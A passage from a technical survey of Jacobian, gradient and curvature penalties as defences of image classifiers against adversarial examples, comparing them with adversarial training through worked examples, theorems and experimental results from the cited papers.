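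Let K be the number of classes, and draw a vector v uniformly from the unit sphere in K dimensions. The number v·z is a weighted sum of the logits, and its gradient with respect to the input is vᵀJ, which takes one backward pass. The squared length of this gradient is

‖vᵀJ‖² = vᵀJJᵀv = Σᵢⱼ vᵢvⱼ (JJᵀ)ᵢⱼ

For i ≠ j, the product vᵢvⱼ averages to zero, because flipping the sign of vᵢ gives an equally likely vector. The squares v₁², …, v_K² all have the same average, by symmetry, and always sum to one, so each averages 1/K. Only the diagonal of JJᵀ remains, and its entries sum to ‖J‖_F². Hence

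‖J‖_F² = K · E[‖vᵀJ‖²]

For J = diag(3, 1), a unit vector v = (cos φ, sin φ) gives the estimate 2(9 cos²φ + sin²φ), which ranges from 2 to 18 and averages 10. For diag(√5, √5), every v gives exactly 10. The estimate is noisiest when a few directions account for most of J's stretching.

Hoffman and colleagues prove that, for K classes, the standard deviation of one estimate is at most √(2(K − 1)/(K + 2)) times the true value. That factor is 1.22 for ten classes and below 1.42 for any number of classes. A single estimate can therefore be far off, but training needs only the average over a batch. With 100 pictures of similar sensitivity, the error falls to about 12% or less. On MNIST's handwritten digits, training with one random direction per picture gave practically the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as training with the exact penalty.

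On one GPU, training a small MNIST network with the penalty took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training. Training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took about twice as long, the largest increase that Hoffman and colleagues saw. They acknowledge that Varga and colleagues had used the same estimate in 2017, without analysing its error. The formula for the sampled estimate printed in Hoffman and colleagues' paper omits the factor K (C in its notation), which makes the penalty K times too weak, but the accompanying algorithm includes it.

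Developers can estimate the spectral norm by power iteration. They start from a random input direction, multiply it by J and then by Jᵀ, rescale the result to length one, and repeat. The direction turns towards the one that J stretches most. For diag(3, 1) and a start along (1, 1), the estimated norm is 2.24 at first, 2.98 after one round and 3.00 after two. Jakubovitz and Giryes mention the spectral norm as an alternative to their Frobenius penalty, but note that it takes more computation.

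### Early tests against attacks

Ross and Doshi-Velez turned the gradient penalty into a defence against adversarial examples in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks by Regularizing their Input Gradients* (2018). Their penalty is the squared length of the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input, as in double backpropagation. Jakubovitz and Giryes tested it alongside their own Jacobian penalty.

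Jakubovitz and Giryes trained each network normally, then continued training with the Frobenius penalty. A developer can therefore apply the penalty to an existing network. On MNIST, this approach gave slightly higher clean accuracy than applying the penalty from the start (98.44% instead of 98.35%). Their loss uses the square root of the summed squares, so their λ values are not comparable with those of Hoffman and colleagues.

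Their main attack was DeepFool, which treats the decision boundaries as flat, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. The table gives the average L2 length of the perturbations DeepFool needed, as a percentage of the image's L2 length.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.67 | 1.21 | 0.61 |
| Adversarial training | 22.38 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Gradient penalty | 23.43 | 1.43 | 0.76 |
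| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 29.03 | 2.08 | too slow to run |
| Jacobian penalty | 34.24 | 3.42 | 1.55 |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 36.29 | 6.03 | 3.34 |

On CIFAR-10, the Jacobian penalty nearly tripled the distance, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 88.79% to 89.16%. Raising λ to 2 increased the distance further, to 4.83%, but reduced clean accuracy to 86.30%. At λ = 5, the distance fell to 4.60% and clean accuracy to 81.46%, presumably because the leads had begun to shrink faster than the Jacobian.

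The adversarial training in this table is much weaker than the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues. Jakubovitz and Giryes mixed some perturbed images into ordinary batches and chose the share that worked best. In a separate MNIST test with DeepFool examples, raising this share from 10% to 50% reduced the distance from 23.73% to 18.74%, less than with no defence. Their conclusion that the Jacobian penalty generally beats adversarial training therefore applies only to this weak version.

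These experiments could not exclude gradient masking for either penalty, because all three attacks rely on derivatives and Jakubovitz and Giryes ran neither PGD nor any gradient-free attack. DeepFool finds real adversarial examples, but not necessarily the closest ones, so its distances are upper bounds on the minimum. The other two attacks were FGSM, which takes a single step, and JSMA, which changes one influential pixel at a time.

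The gap in the evidence matters most for the gradient penalty, because FGSM follows the gradient that this penalty shrinks. DeepFool uses differences between logits, so high confidence alone does not make it fail, and the gradient penalty increased the DeepFool distance on CIFAR-10 by only 18%. The gradient penalty did outperform the Jacobian penalty against JSMA on MNIST. Jakubovitz and Giryes attribute this to their Jacobian penalty protecting against changes of small Euclidean length, whereas JSMA makes large changes to a few pixels.

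Hoffman and colleagues used stronger attacks and applied the penalty throughout training, with λ = 0.01. On MNIST, the Jacobian's average Frobenius norm on test images fell from 32.9 to 1.1, while clean accuracy stayed at about 99%. On CIFAR-10, with a small convolutional network, the norm fell from 115.1 to 4.0 and clean accuracy fell from 76.8% to 75.4%. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, also reduced the norm, to 29.4. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised it to 184.2 but gave the best clean accuracy, 80.7%.

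Although the norm fell thirtyfold, Hoffman and colleagues report that the penalty could typically only double the distance an attacker had to cover without hurting clean accuracy much. Much of the reduction in the Jacobian must have come with smaller leads, as in the example where halving w left the boundary in place.

The tests used random noise, FGSM, PGD with steps of 1/255, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest L2 perturbation by minimising a loss on the logits. On MNIST, the Jacobian penalty alone outperformed adversarial training under both PGD and Carlini–Wagner. Adversarial training was again a weak baseline, because it used FGSM examples with budgets of at most 0.01, while the PGD attack could change each pixel by up to 32/255, or about 0.125.

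On CIFAR-10, the penalty improved robustness to noise and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Combining it with adversarial training gave mixed results against PGD once accuracy had fallen far. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that PGD overestimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and that the penalty simplifies the loss surface PGD searches.

On ResNet-18, Hoffman and colleagues' Carlini–Wagner attack failed to fool the classifier on some images at any distance, and they say they had not tuned it carefully. Carlini and colleagues treat this pattern as a sign of a failing attack, because an attacker who can change an image without limit can fool any classifier. Hoffman and colleagues' tests are still the most convincing in the three early papers. Because the attack uses logits, saturated probabilities are unlikely to explain the gains, but without a gradient-free attack the tests cannot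 rule out other forms of masking.

### Applying the penalty away from the training pictures

A penalty at the training images controls J only at those points. Jakubovitz and Giryes measured the average Frobenius norm of J on MNIST, at the original images and at versions perturbed by DeepFool. From the original to the perturbed images, the norm rose by about a third in the undefended network, from 0.14 to 0.188, and by about three quarters in the penalised network, from 0.0315 to 0.055. The penalised network was still much less sensitive at both sets of images, but its relative advantage was smaller close to the decision boundary.

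Computing J requires no label, so a developer can also apply the penalty at inputs that belong to no class. Paknezhad, Ngo and colleagues (*Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis*, 2022) argue that networks are vulnerable partly because training data leave most of the input space empty, so training does not determine how the network's outputs vary there. They added Gaussian noise to training pictures to make unlabelled inputs, then applied the Jacobian penalty at both the noisy and the original pictures.

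| Dataset | DeepFool distance, penalty on training pictures | DeepFool distance, with unlabelled points | Clean accuracy | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.56% | 3.98% | 88.01% → 87.78% | 12.5 → 25.8 |
| Imagenette | 2.57% | 2.73% | 85.52% → 85.29% | 16.8 → 34.6 |

The gains are small given that training time doubles. Injecting the noise into hidden layers instead gave larger distances, 4.42% on CIFAR-10 and 4.21% on Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes.

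The unlabelled points also probably do not fill the space around the pictures. The recipe sets the standard deviation of the noise in each input value to three times the average distance between two training pictures. Across CIFAR-10's 3,072 values, noise of that size would move a picture about 166 times that average distance, far from anything a camera could produce. The benefit may therefore come from smoothing the network in general. Jakubovitz and Giryes had tried penalising J at perturbed pictures and at points where its norm was largest, but got their best results at the original pictures.

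The MNIST figures are harder to believe. Paknezhad and colleagues report that DeepFool's perturbations were 561% of the image's norm with the Jacobian penalty and 1,083% with the unlabelled points added. Yet turning an image of one digit into an image of another takes a perturbation of at most about twice the image's norm. Either DeepFool had stopped finding nearby adversarial examples, as happens under gradient masking, or the figures have a scaling error.

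The unlabelled points also improved results in their FGSM and PGD tests, but they included no gradient-free attack. They also excluded images that the model misclassified before any attack, which gives a higher robust accuracy than the usual definition. In one of their PGD tests on Imagenette, a network with the Jacobian penalty scored 8.54% and an adversarially trained one 67.22%, the reverse of the ranking that Jakubovitz and Giryes reported.

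### Limiting the most influential pixel

Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, penalise the Jacobian's two-to-infinity norm, which is the largest Euclidean length of any row of a matrix. Their Jacobian has one row per input value, so this norm is the length of the longest column of J as defined here. It measures how far the logits can move when one input value changes by one unit. For diag(3, 1) it is 3, the same as the spectral norm.

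In larger matrices, the two-to-infinity norm and the spectral norm can differ widely. Suppose one logit is the sum of all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture and the others are constant. Every column of J then has length 1, so the two-to-infinity norm is 1, but the spectral norm is √3,072, or about 55. An L-infinity attacker with budget ε can shift that logit by 3,072ε. The two-to-infinity norm is the exact limit for an attacker who must keep the total absolute size of the changes small, whereas FGSM and PGD usually have an L-infinity budget.

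Computing the Jacobian's 3,072 columns one by one takes too much computation. Tsyganov and colleagues instead draw random vectors s whose entries are +1 or −1, compute JᵀJs, and multiply the result by s entry by entry. Averaged over many draws, the entries approach the squared column lengths, because the other terms have random signs and cancel. They then pick the column with the largest estimate and compute its length exactly. An older method, a version of power iteration, can settle on the wrong column. Even for diag(2, 1), it returns 1 instead of 2 for about 29.5% of random starts.

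Tsyganov and colleagues compared four penalties on a WideResNet-16-10. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD was 11.7% without a penalty, 13.3% with the Frobenius norm and 14.5% with the two-to-infinity norm. On Tiny-ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 20.2%, 20.7% and 23.4%. Accuracy there was 20.0% with the spectral norm and 19.7% with the infinity operator norm. Each figure is an average of three runs. The attack took only two PGD steps, far too few to rule out gradient masking or to show how the penalties would rank under a strong attack.

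### Penalising each layer separately

A network's input Jacobian is the product of its layers' Jacobians. Gu and Rigazio proposed penalising the full Jacobian in 2014, but they found that this required too much computation, so they penalised the layers' Jacobians instead. Hoffman and colleagues object that this restricts the network more than necessary. For example, two layers with Jacobians diag(3, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 3) have the product diag(0.3, 0.3). The network as a whole is insensitive to input changes, with a squared Frobenius norm of 0.18, but the layerwise penalty is large because each layer's squared norm is 9.01.

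Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, returns to the layer-wise approach. In a fully connected layer with weight matrix W, each unit i computes a weighted sum aᵢ of its inputs and passes it through an activation function φ. The derivatives of that unit's output are φ′(aᵢ) times row i of W. The penalty is therefore

R = (1/N) Σ_layers Σᵢ φ′(aᵢ)² ‖Wᵢ‖²

where N is the number of layers and Wᵢ is row i of the layer's weight matrix. The inner sum is exactly the squared Frobenius norm of the layer's Jacobian. The developer can compute it during the forward pass, without backpropagating to the input. For ReLU units, φ′ is 1 when a unit is active and 0 otherwise, so the penalty becomes a form of weight decay that applies only to active units.

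Martnishn ran 960 experiments on small fully connected networks, covering four activation functions, six regularisation settings, eight datasets and five random seeds. Average test accuracy was 76.70% with the layer-wise penalty and 76.27% with no regularisation, a small but statistically significant difference. With a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, it was 76.36%. Dropout (76.55%) and spectral normalisation (76.43%), which limits the spectral norm of each weight matrix, were not significantly worse than the layer-wise penalty.

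None of these experiments included an adversarial attack. The corrupted datasets had wrong labels or random noise, and Martnishn warns against extending the results to adversarial perturbations without further tests.

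## When the two defences amount to the same thing

Adversarial training evaluates the network at an altered image, while a derivative penalty uses only the original. If the allowed change is small enough, both can lead to the same training objective. One-step adversarial training is then approximately equivalent to penalising the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. A later theorem proves an exact equivalence between PGD training and a penalty on the input Jacobian, but under conditions that ordinary training does not meet.

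### The worst loss in a small ball

Write g for the loss-input gradient ∇ₓL at x. After a small change δ the loss is about L(x) + gᵀδ, so to first order the attacker wants to make gᵀδ as large as possible within the budget ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε. (In this section a subscript p is the exponent of a norm, and p in the expression p − y is still the vector of probabilities.) Hölder's inequality gives the limit:

gᵀδ ≤ ‖δ‖_p ‖g‖_p*, where 1/p + 1/p* = 1

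The norm with exponent p* is called the dual of the norm with exponent p. The attacker can reach the limit by giving each entry of δ the sign of the matching entry of g and a size proportional to |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)). Hence

max L(x + δ) over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε ≈ L(x) + ε‖g‖_p*

The left side is what adversarial training minimises for one picture, and the right side is the clean loss plus a gradient penalty of weight ε. Lyu, Huang and Liang derived this formula and worked out three cases in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015). The table shows these cases for a budget of 0.1 in the two-dimensional example from the first section, where w = (3, −4), the clean loss is 0.313 and g is about (−0.81, 1.08).

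| Attacker's limit | Worst δ | Norm of g in the penalty | First-order estimate | True worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (−0.1, 0.1) | sum of absolute entries, 1.88 | 0.502 | 0.554 |
| L2 | (−0.06, 0.08) | Euclidean length, 1.34 | 0.448 | 0.474 |
| L1 (total absolute change) | (0, 0.1) | largest absolute entry, 1.08 | 0.421 | 0.437 |

The change in the L-infinity row is the FGSM step. This model's logits are exactly linear, but all three estimates are still too low because the cross-entropy loss rises faster and faster as the lead shrinks.

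To first order, the two methods also change the weights in the same way. The penalty requires double backpropagation to find how g varies with the weights. Training on x + δ uses only ordinary backpropagation at the perturbed picture, but the weight gradient there differs from the one at x by about ε times the weight gradient of ‖g‖_p*. Training on the perturbed picture therefore approximates the effect of the mixed second derivatives by a finite difference.

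Lyu and colleagues called their method gradient regularisation, but in practice they trained on images perturbed by one step. *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016) gave a backpropagation algorithm for the gradient penalty itself, and treated several forms of adversarial training as approximations to that penalty.

The formula contains the norm of g, whereas the double backpropagation described in the previous section penalises its square. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) covers such cases by pairing each penalty h(δ) on the perturbation with a function h* of the gradient. Suppose the size of δ has no fixed limit, but ‖δ‖₂²/(4λ) is subtracted from the attacker's gain. To first order, the attacker's best choice is δ = 2λg, which gives a net gain of λ‖g‖₂², the squared gradient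 penalty. The squared penalty therefore corresponds to an attacker who makes larger changes to pictures with larger gradients.

### Testing the match at small budgets

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, applied the formula to training on an equal mixture of clean and perturbed pictures, which halves the weight of the penalty to ε/2. They then tested the match on CIFAR-10 with small convolutional networks, each trained in one of these ways at a range of strengths:

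- a penalty on the L1 or L2 norm of the loss-input gradient;
- a mixture of clean pictures and pictures perturbed by a one-step L-infinity or L2 attack;
- PGD training with seven steps;
- the cross-Lipschitz penalty of Hein and Andriushchenko.

Each one-step training method gave almost the same gradient norms, vulnerability and clean accuracy as its matching penalty across the range of strengths. At a given clean accuracy, the gradient penalties, one-step training and PGD training all left the networks about equally vulnerable. The cross-Lipschitz penalty did clearly worse at high strengths.

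The choice of gradient norm to penalise made little difference. The average L1 and L2 norms were almost exactly proportional across these networks, so penalising one also reduced the other.

The test attack was PGD with a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255. The results are good evidence that first-order effects dominate at that scale, but they don't show whether the same is true at the budgets used in standard benchmarks.

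The formula also corrects an estimate from the first section. Goodfellow and colleagues expected an attacker's effect on a linear score to grow in proportion to the number of input values, for weights of a given average size. But developers normally start training with weights of typical size 1/√d in a layer with d inputs. The sum of the d absolute gradient entries then grows like √d, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved for untrained networks with many common architectures. They measured the same growth in networks trained on CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged to up to 256 pixels a side, but strong enough PGD training removed it.

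### A theorem for the whole Jacobian

The gradient g is only one weighted combination of the rows of J. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, prove a link between adversarial training and the whole matrix. In their version of adversarial training, the attacker tries to move the logits as far as possible from their values at x, and the developer minimises

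L(x, y) + λ · max ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖_q over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

This is closer to TRADES than to the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues. According to the theorem, it is equivalent to minimising

L(x, y) + λε · ‖J(x)‖_{p,q}

Here ‖J‖_{p,q} is the operator norm defined in the previous section. The theorem requires all of the following:

- The network is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are, and the whole ball of radius ε around x lies inside one linear region. J is then the same at every point the attacker may reach.
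- The attacker uses PGD with a step size α that tends to infinity.
- The attacker maximises the Lq distance between the clean and perturbed logits, with p and q each equal to 1, 2 or infinity. The proof does not cover cross-entropy.

Inside one linear region, f(x + δ) − f(x) equals J(x)δ exactly. Its largest Lq length over the ball is ε‖J(x)‖_{p,q} by definition, so the two objectives are equal whatever the step size. The infinite step size matters because developers can only approximate the maximum. With it, PGD performs the same calculation as power iteration, the procedure for estimating the spectral norm in the previous section. For p = q = 2, each PGD step works as follows:

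1. Run the network forwards at x + δ and subtract the clean logits, which gives Jδ.
2. Backpropagate the distance to the input, which gives a vector in the direction of JᵀJδ.
3. Take the step and project back into the ball. An infinite step makes the old position irrelevant, so the new δ is simply ε times the unit vector in the direction of JᵀJδ.

The attack has to start from a random δ, as in TRADES. For an L-infinity budget, step 3 keeps only the signs of the backpropagated vector, as FGSM does.

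The theorem does not guarantee that either procedure finds the true maximum. Some operator norms are easy to compute exactly, such as the (1, 2) norm, which is the length of the longest column of J and the quantity Tsyganov and colleagues penalise. But the (∞, 2) norm, which matches an L-infinity attacker and a Euclidean distance between logits, is NP-hard to compute. For that norm, PGD and the matching iteration take identical steps and may both stop short of the maximum.

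### PGD as power iteration on two small matrices

As an example, let J = diag(3, 1) and let the starting direction be (1, 1)/√2. Each step multiplies the direction by JᵀJ = diag(9, 1) and rescales it to length one. One step gives the direction (9, 1), and two steps give (81, 1). The dominant direction, the one that J stretches most, is (1, 0).

For J = diag(3, 2.9), JᵀJ is diag(9, 8.41). One step turns (1, 1) into (9, 8.41), which points in almost the same direction. The table gives the angle to the dominant direction and the factor by which J stretches the current direction.

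| Steps | diag(3, 1): angle | diag(3, 1): stretch | diag(3, 2.9): angle | diag(3, 2.9): stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45° | 2.24 | 45° | 2.950 |
| 1 | 6.3° | 2.98 | 43.1° | 2.954 |
| 2 | 0.7° | 3.00 | 41.1° | 2.957 |
| 10 | 0.0° | 3.00 | 26.9° | 2.980 |

How fast the search converges to the dominant direction depends on the squared ratio of the two largest singular values. With diag(3, 2.9) it takes 33 steps to get as close as a single step does with diag(3, 1). But slow convergence weakens the attack only slightly, because when the singular values are close, every direction gives almost the same stretch. With diag(3, 2.9), the starting direction already achieves 98% of the maximum.

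### The experiments on CIFAR-10

Roth and colleagues tested how far the link extends beyond the theorem's conditions. They trained a seven-layer convolutional network and a much larger one, WRN-28-10, and tuned the penalties so that clean accuracy roughly matched that of PGD training.

| Training | 7-layer network | WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| PGD with an L2 budget | 83.6% | 91.8% |
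| Penalty on the spectral norm of J | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 | 82.9% | – |
| Penalty on the (∞, 2) norm of J | 83.0% | – |
| Penalty on the spectral norm of each weight matrix | 81.5% | – |

Under ten-step PGD attacks with increasing perturbation budgets, accuracy fell along nearly the same curve for the PGD-trained network and the network with the spectral penalty on J, in both architectures. The penalty on each weight matrix barely improved on ordinary training. That penalty limits how steep the network can be anywhere in input space, including the empty regions between classes where a good classifier should change sharply, whereas the penalty on J applies only at training images.

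Roth and colleagues computed the Jacobian of the penultimate layer, rather than of the logits, at 200 test images and at perturbed versions of them to see why the curves match. Both PGD training and the spectral penalty had reduced the singular values considerably. The perturbations that PGD found pointed mostly along the dominant singular directions and aligned steadily less with lower-ranked ones. This pattern held for every training method, but not for a network with random weights. The alignment weakened at larger perturbation budgets, as expected if the network is less linear over longer distances.

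They also measured how far the penultimate layer departs from its linear approximation as the input moves away from a test image. In the networks with PGD training or the spectral penalty, the approximation error stayed small up to about the training budget, even in the attacker's direction. It was much larger in the ordinary network, where the largest singular value also rose quickly with distance.

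Another measurement tracked the linear regions directly. Two inputs lie in the same region of a ReLU network if they activate the same units, so the share of units that keep their state when the input changes slightly indicates how large the regions are. Near test pictures, more units kept their state with both PGD training and the spectral penalty than with ordinary training. Neither method had any effect near random points in input space. The two defences seem to make the network smoother in the same places.

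These results fit the theorem but don't test it cleanly. The theorem assumes a distance between logits and an infinite step size, whereas the PGD training used cross-entropy and steps of a fifth of the budget. In a separate test, larger training steps increased robustness up to a point and then made little difference. All the attacks in the evaluation were gradient-based, although Roth and colleagues report that attacks with more than ten steps led to the same conclusions.

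A larger problem is that the penalty may not have been purely local. Roth and colleagues describe two versions, both of which use a direction v found by power iteration. One penalises the squared spectral norm of J, and the other penalises ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖₂², which they found slightly more stable. Their settings for the spectral penalty list the same ε of 1.75 as for the L2 attack, so they apparently used the second version. If so, the penalty used the networks' outputs on pictures perturbed by the full budget. The matching curves would then mainly show that two ways of choosing a perturbation produce similar robustness. They would be weaker evidence about penalties that use only derivatives at x, such as that of Hoffman and colleagues.

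### Do Frobenius and single-gradient penalties do worse?

Roth and colleagues also use the link to argue that FGSM training and gradient penalties protect poorly against iterative attacks, because one gradient amounts to a single round of power iteration, which generally does not find the dominant direction. They expect a Frobenius penalty to protect less well than a spectral one, because it controls the largest singular value only indirectly. They did not test either kind of penalty.

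The argument about single gradients is doubtful even in a linear region. With two classes, p − y always points along (−1, 1) or (1, −1), so the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a multiple of the difference between the two rows of J. Among steps of the same L2 length, one along this gradient reduces the correct class's lead the most. If J = diag(3, 2.9), a step of length ε along the gradient reduces the lead by 4.17ε. Many rounds of power iteration would eventually find the dominant direction, which moves the logits furthest, but a step of the same length along it reduces the lead by only 3ε.

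In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiment, gradient penalties and one-step training did as well as PGD training, which also counts against the argument, at least at small budgets. Roth and colleagues' conclusion is right for FGSM training at 8/255, where Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network scored 0.0% under PGD. A failure this complete suggests that the gradient changes within the ball. Slow power iteration is probably not the cause, because in a linear region with two classes, FGSM finds the worst L-infinity change in a single step.

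The case against the Frobenius norm is weaker than Roth and colleagues suggest. They describe it as the sum of the singular values, but it is the square root of the sum of their squares. For diag(3, 1), the Frobenius norm is therefore about 3.16, not 4, and the spectral norm is 3. With ten classes, the Jacobian J has at most ten non-zero singular values, so its Frobenius norm is at most √10, or about 3.2, times its spectral norm. With 1,000 classes, the factor could reach about 32, so the choice of norm could matter more on ImageNet.

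Johansson, Engsner and colleagues (2022) compared the two penalties directly in *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* and found that neither was better across all datasets and attacks. They estimated the spectral norm of J at each training image by power iteration, and one round was accurate enough. The example of diag(3, 2.9) suggests how one round can be enough, since the estimate of the norm can be close long before the estimate of the direction is. In the Tiny-ImageNet test of Tsyganov and colleagues, the Frobenius penalty did slightly better than the spectral one, though under a very weak attack.

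A small gradient is not sufficient evidence of equivalence either. Le and colleagues compared a PGD-trained model with one trained with Jacobian regularisation, and the second had smaller loss-input gradients. High confidence can also make these gradients small, as the first section explained, so they don't establish that the second model is more robust, although the close relation between gradient size and robustness in the experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues might suggest it. Only attacking the models can show which is more robust.

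### Cross-entropy and practical budgets

Most adversarial training uses cross-entropy, and with that loss PGD is no longer power iteration. The attacker backpropagates p − y at the current point instead of the change in the logits. Within one linear region and with two classes, the direction of p − y is fixed, so every L2 step has the same direction. That direction is 18° from the dominant one for diag(3, 1) and 44° from it for diag(3, 2.9). With more classes, p − y can turn during the attack as the probabilities of the wrong classes change, but it need not turn towards the dominant direction. Roth and colleagues analyse this case in an appendix but do not extend the theorem to it.

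What a first-order expansion does show for cross-entropy is the link to the gradient penalty. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, use it to split PGD training into a part that places the decision boundary and a part that smooths the function around it. They argue that TRADES smooths more strongly. The robust term in TRADES has no first-order part, because the difference between the two outputs and its gradient are both zero at x. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the leading part is

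½ δᵀJᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Jδ

so for small budgets TRADES does penalise the Jacobian, with weights that depend on the predicted probabilities. For two classes the largest value within an L2 budget is ½ε²p₁p₂ times the squared length of the difference between the rows of J. The factor p₁p₂ is 0.24 when the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, but about 0.01 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. As with the gradient penalty, the pressure on J nearly disappears once the network is confident.

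For a plain Jacobian penalty, Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, prove an inequality instead of an equivalence. The length of p − y is at most √2, so ‖g‖₂ is at most √2‖J‖_F. They deduce that the first-order estimate of the worst loss within an L2 budget is at most

L(x, y) + ε/2 + ε‖J‖_F²

For L-infinity budgets, the bound is L(x, y) plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of all the entries of J. Both bounds can be very loose. For example, if J = diag(3, 1), the correct class has a probability of 0.99 and the L2 budget is 0.1, the clean loss is 0.010 and the bound is 1.06. If the logits are linear, however, the attacker can raise the loss to only 0.014. Wu and Li acknowledge that their penalties may be too strong and multiply them by an adjustable weight. The weighted sum may no longer be a bound, but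 their experiments, on MNIST only, support using it as a substitute for the adversarial loss.

The other gap between theorem and practice is that the theorem covers only one linear region, while a ball of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 picture will usually cross many. Roth and colleagues argue that the link still holds approximately while J stays roughly constant, and their measurements suggest that J does so in networks already trained with PGD or with their penalty. J was far less stable in the ordinary network, so the approximation is poorest at the start of training, when most of the change is still to come. This affects their penalised networks, which started from an ordinarily trained checkpoint. A proof would have to bound how much J can change each time the attacker crosses into a new region, which depends on the exact weights and on which units are active. Roth and colleagues call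 this highly non-trivial and leave it open.

Even if J were constant, a Jacobian penalty and adversarial training with cross-entropy would have different effects on confidently classified images. In the example with a probability of 0.99, adversarial training can barely reduce the loss any further, while the Jacobian penalty continues to flatten the logits.

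## Curvature, activation functions and the limits of a local penalty

The link between adversarial training and derivative penalties holds only as far as the gradient at x describes the loss in the rest of the allowed region. The next term of the Taylor expansion measures how quickly that description goes wrong:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is again the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of corresponding second derivatives. H describes the curvature of the loss, or how fast g changes as the input changes. A penalty on g at x does not directly limit H.

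Suppose the loss rises by 50t² when the input moves a distance t in one direction, and by 2t in another. At t = 0 the first slope is zero and the second is 2, so a gradient penalty acts only on the second direction. But the loss rises more in the first direction for every t above 0.04, so for any perturbation budget larger than that, the penalty acts on the less dangerous direction. At t = 0.1, for example, the loss has risen by 0.5 in the first direction and 0.2 in the second. A Jacobian penalty fails in the same way if the logits are flat at x and bend nearby.

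FGSM also misses the curved direction because it uses only the gradient at x. A multi-step attack can start slightly away from x, where the slope is 100t and grows with every step. A model trained with a local penalty therefore needs testing with attacks that search the neighbourhood of x.

### How curvature limits the gain from a smaller gradient

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, worked out how slope and curvature together determine the distance to the nearest adversarial example. They took a two-class problem and treated the quadratic expansion as exact. Let c be the rise in loss that changes the label, and let ν be the largest eigenvalue of H, which is the greatest upward curvature in any direction. The L2 distance is then at least

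(√(‖g‖² + 2νc) − ‖g‖) / ν

With no curvature, the bound becomes c/‖g‖, the first-order distance. The table gives the bound for c = 0.5. The 50t² example has a curvature of 100.

| Gradient length | Distance with no curvature | Distance with ν = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.082 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.095 |
| 0 | unlimited | 0.100 |

When the loss is linear, halving the gradient doubles the distance. With a curvature of 100, halving the gradient from 1 to 0.5 increases the distance by about 5%, and reducing the gradient to zero increases it by only about 10%.

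The theorem also gives an upper bound of the same form that uses only the component of g along the direction of greatest curvature. The two bounds are equal when g points in that direction. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between g and the direction of greatest curvature was 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial training, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. The gradient is therefore a fair guide to the direction in which the loss curves most.

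To measure curvature, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared gradients a finite distance apart:

Hz ≈ (∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)) / h

The distance h matters for ReLU networks because their logits are exactly linear within each region. The second derivatives of the logits are therefore zero at almost every point, even though the slope can change at every region boundary. Measuring over a finite h includes those changes.

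They then trained an ordinary ResNet-18 for 20 more epochs on adversarial examples, which greatly reduced the curvature and nearly closed the gap in accuracy between weak and strong attacks. At a budget of 4/255, the ordinary network scored 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD, while the retrained one scored 61.0% and 56.9%. PGD's extra steps gain little if the gradient hardly changes within the budget.

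### CURE, a penalty on curvature

Lower curvature could be the reason adversarial training works, or it could be a side effect. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reduced it directly. Their method, CURE, minimises

L(x) + γ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

where γ is the weight of the penalty and z is a vector of length one along the signs of the gradient, the direction of an FGSM step. They began from the squared Frobenius norm of H, which equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian directions z. Since every direction requires another backward pass and only a few directions have high curvature, they penalise one direction that is likely to be among them.

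This penalty is zero for the loss that rises by 2t, because the slope is the same everywhere. For the loss that rises by 50t², the slope changes from 0 to 10 over a distance of 0.1, so the penalty is 100γ. CURE therefore penalises the direction that a gradient penalty misses, but it does not limit a steep, straight rise.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied CURE for 20 epochs to networks already trained normally on CIFAR-10. The table compares the results with those of ordinary and adversarial training. The PGD attack took 20 steps at 8/255.

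| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
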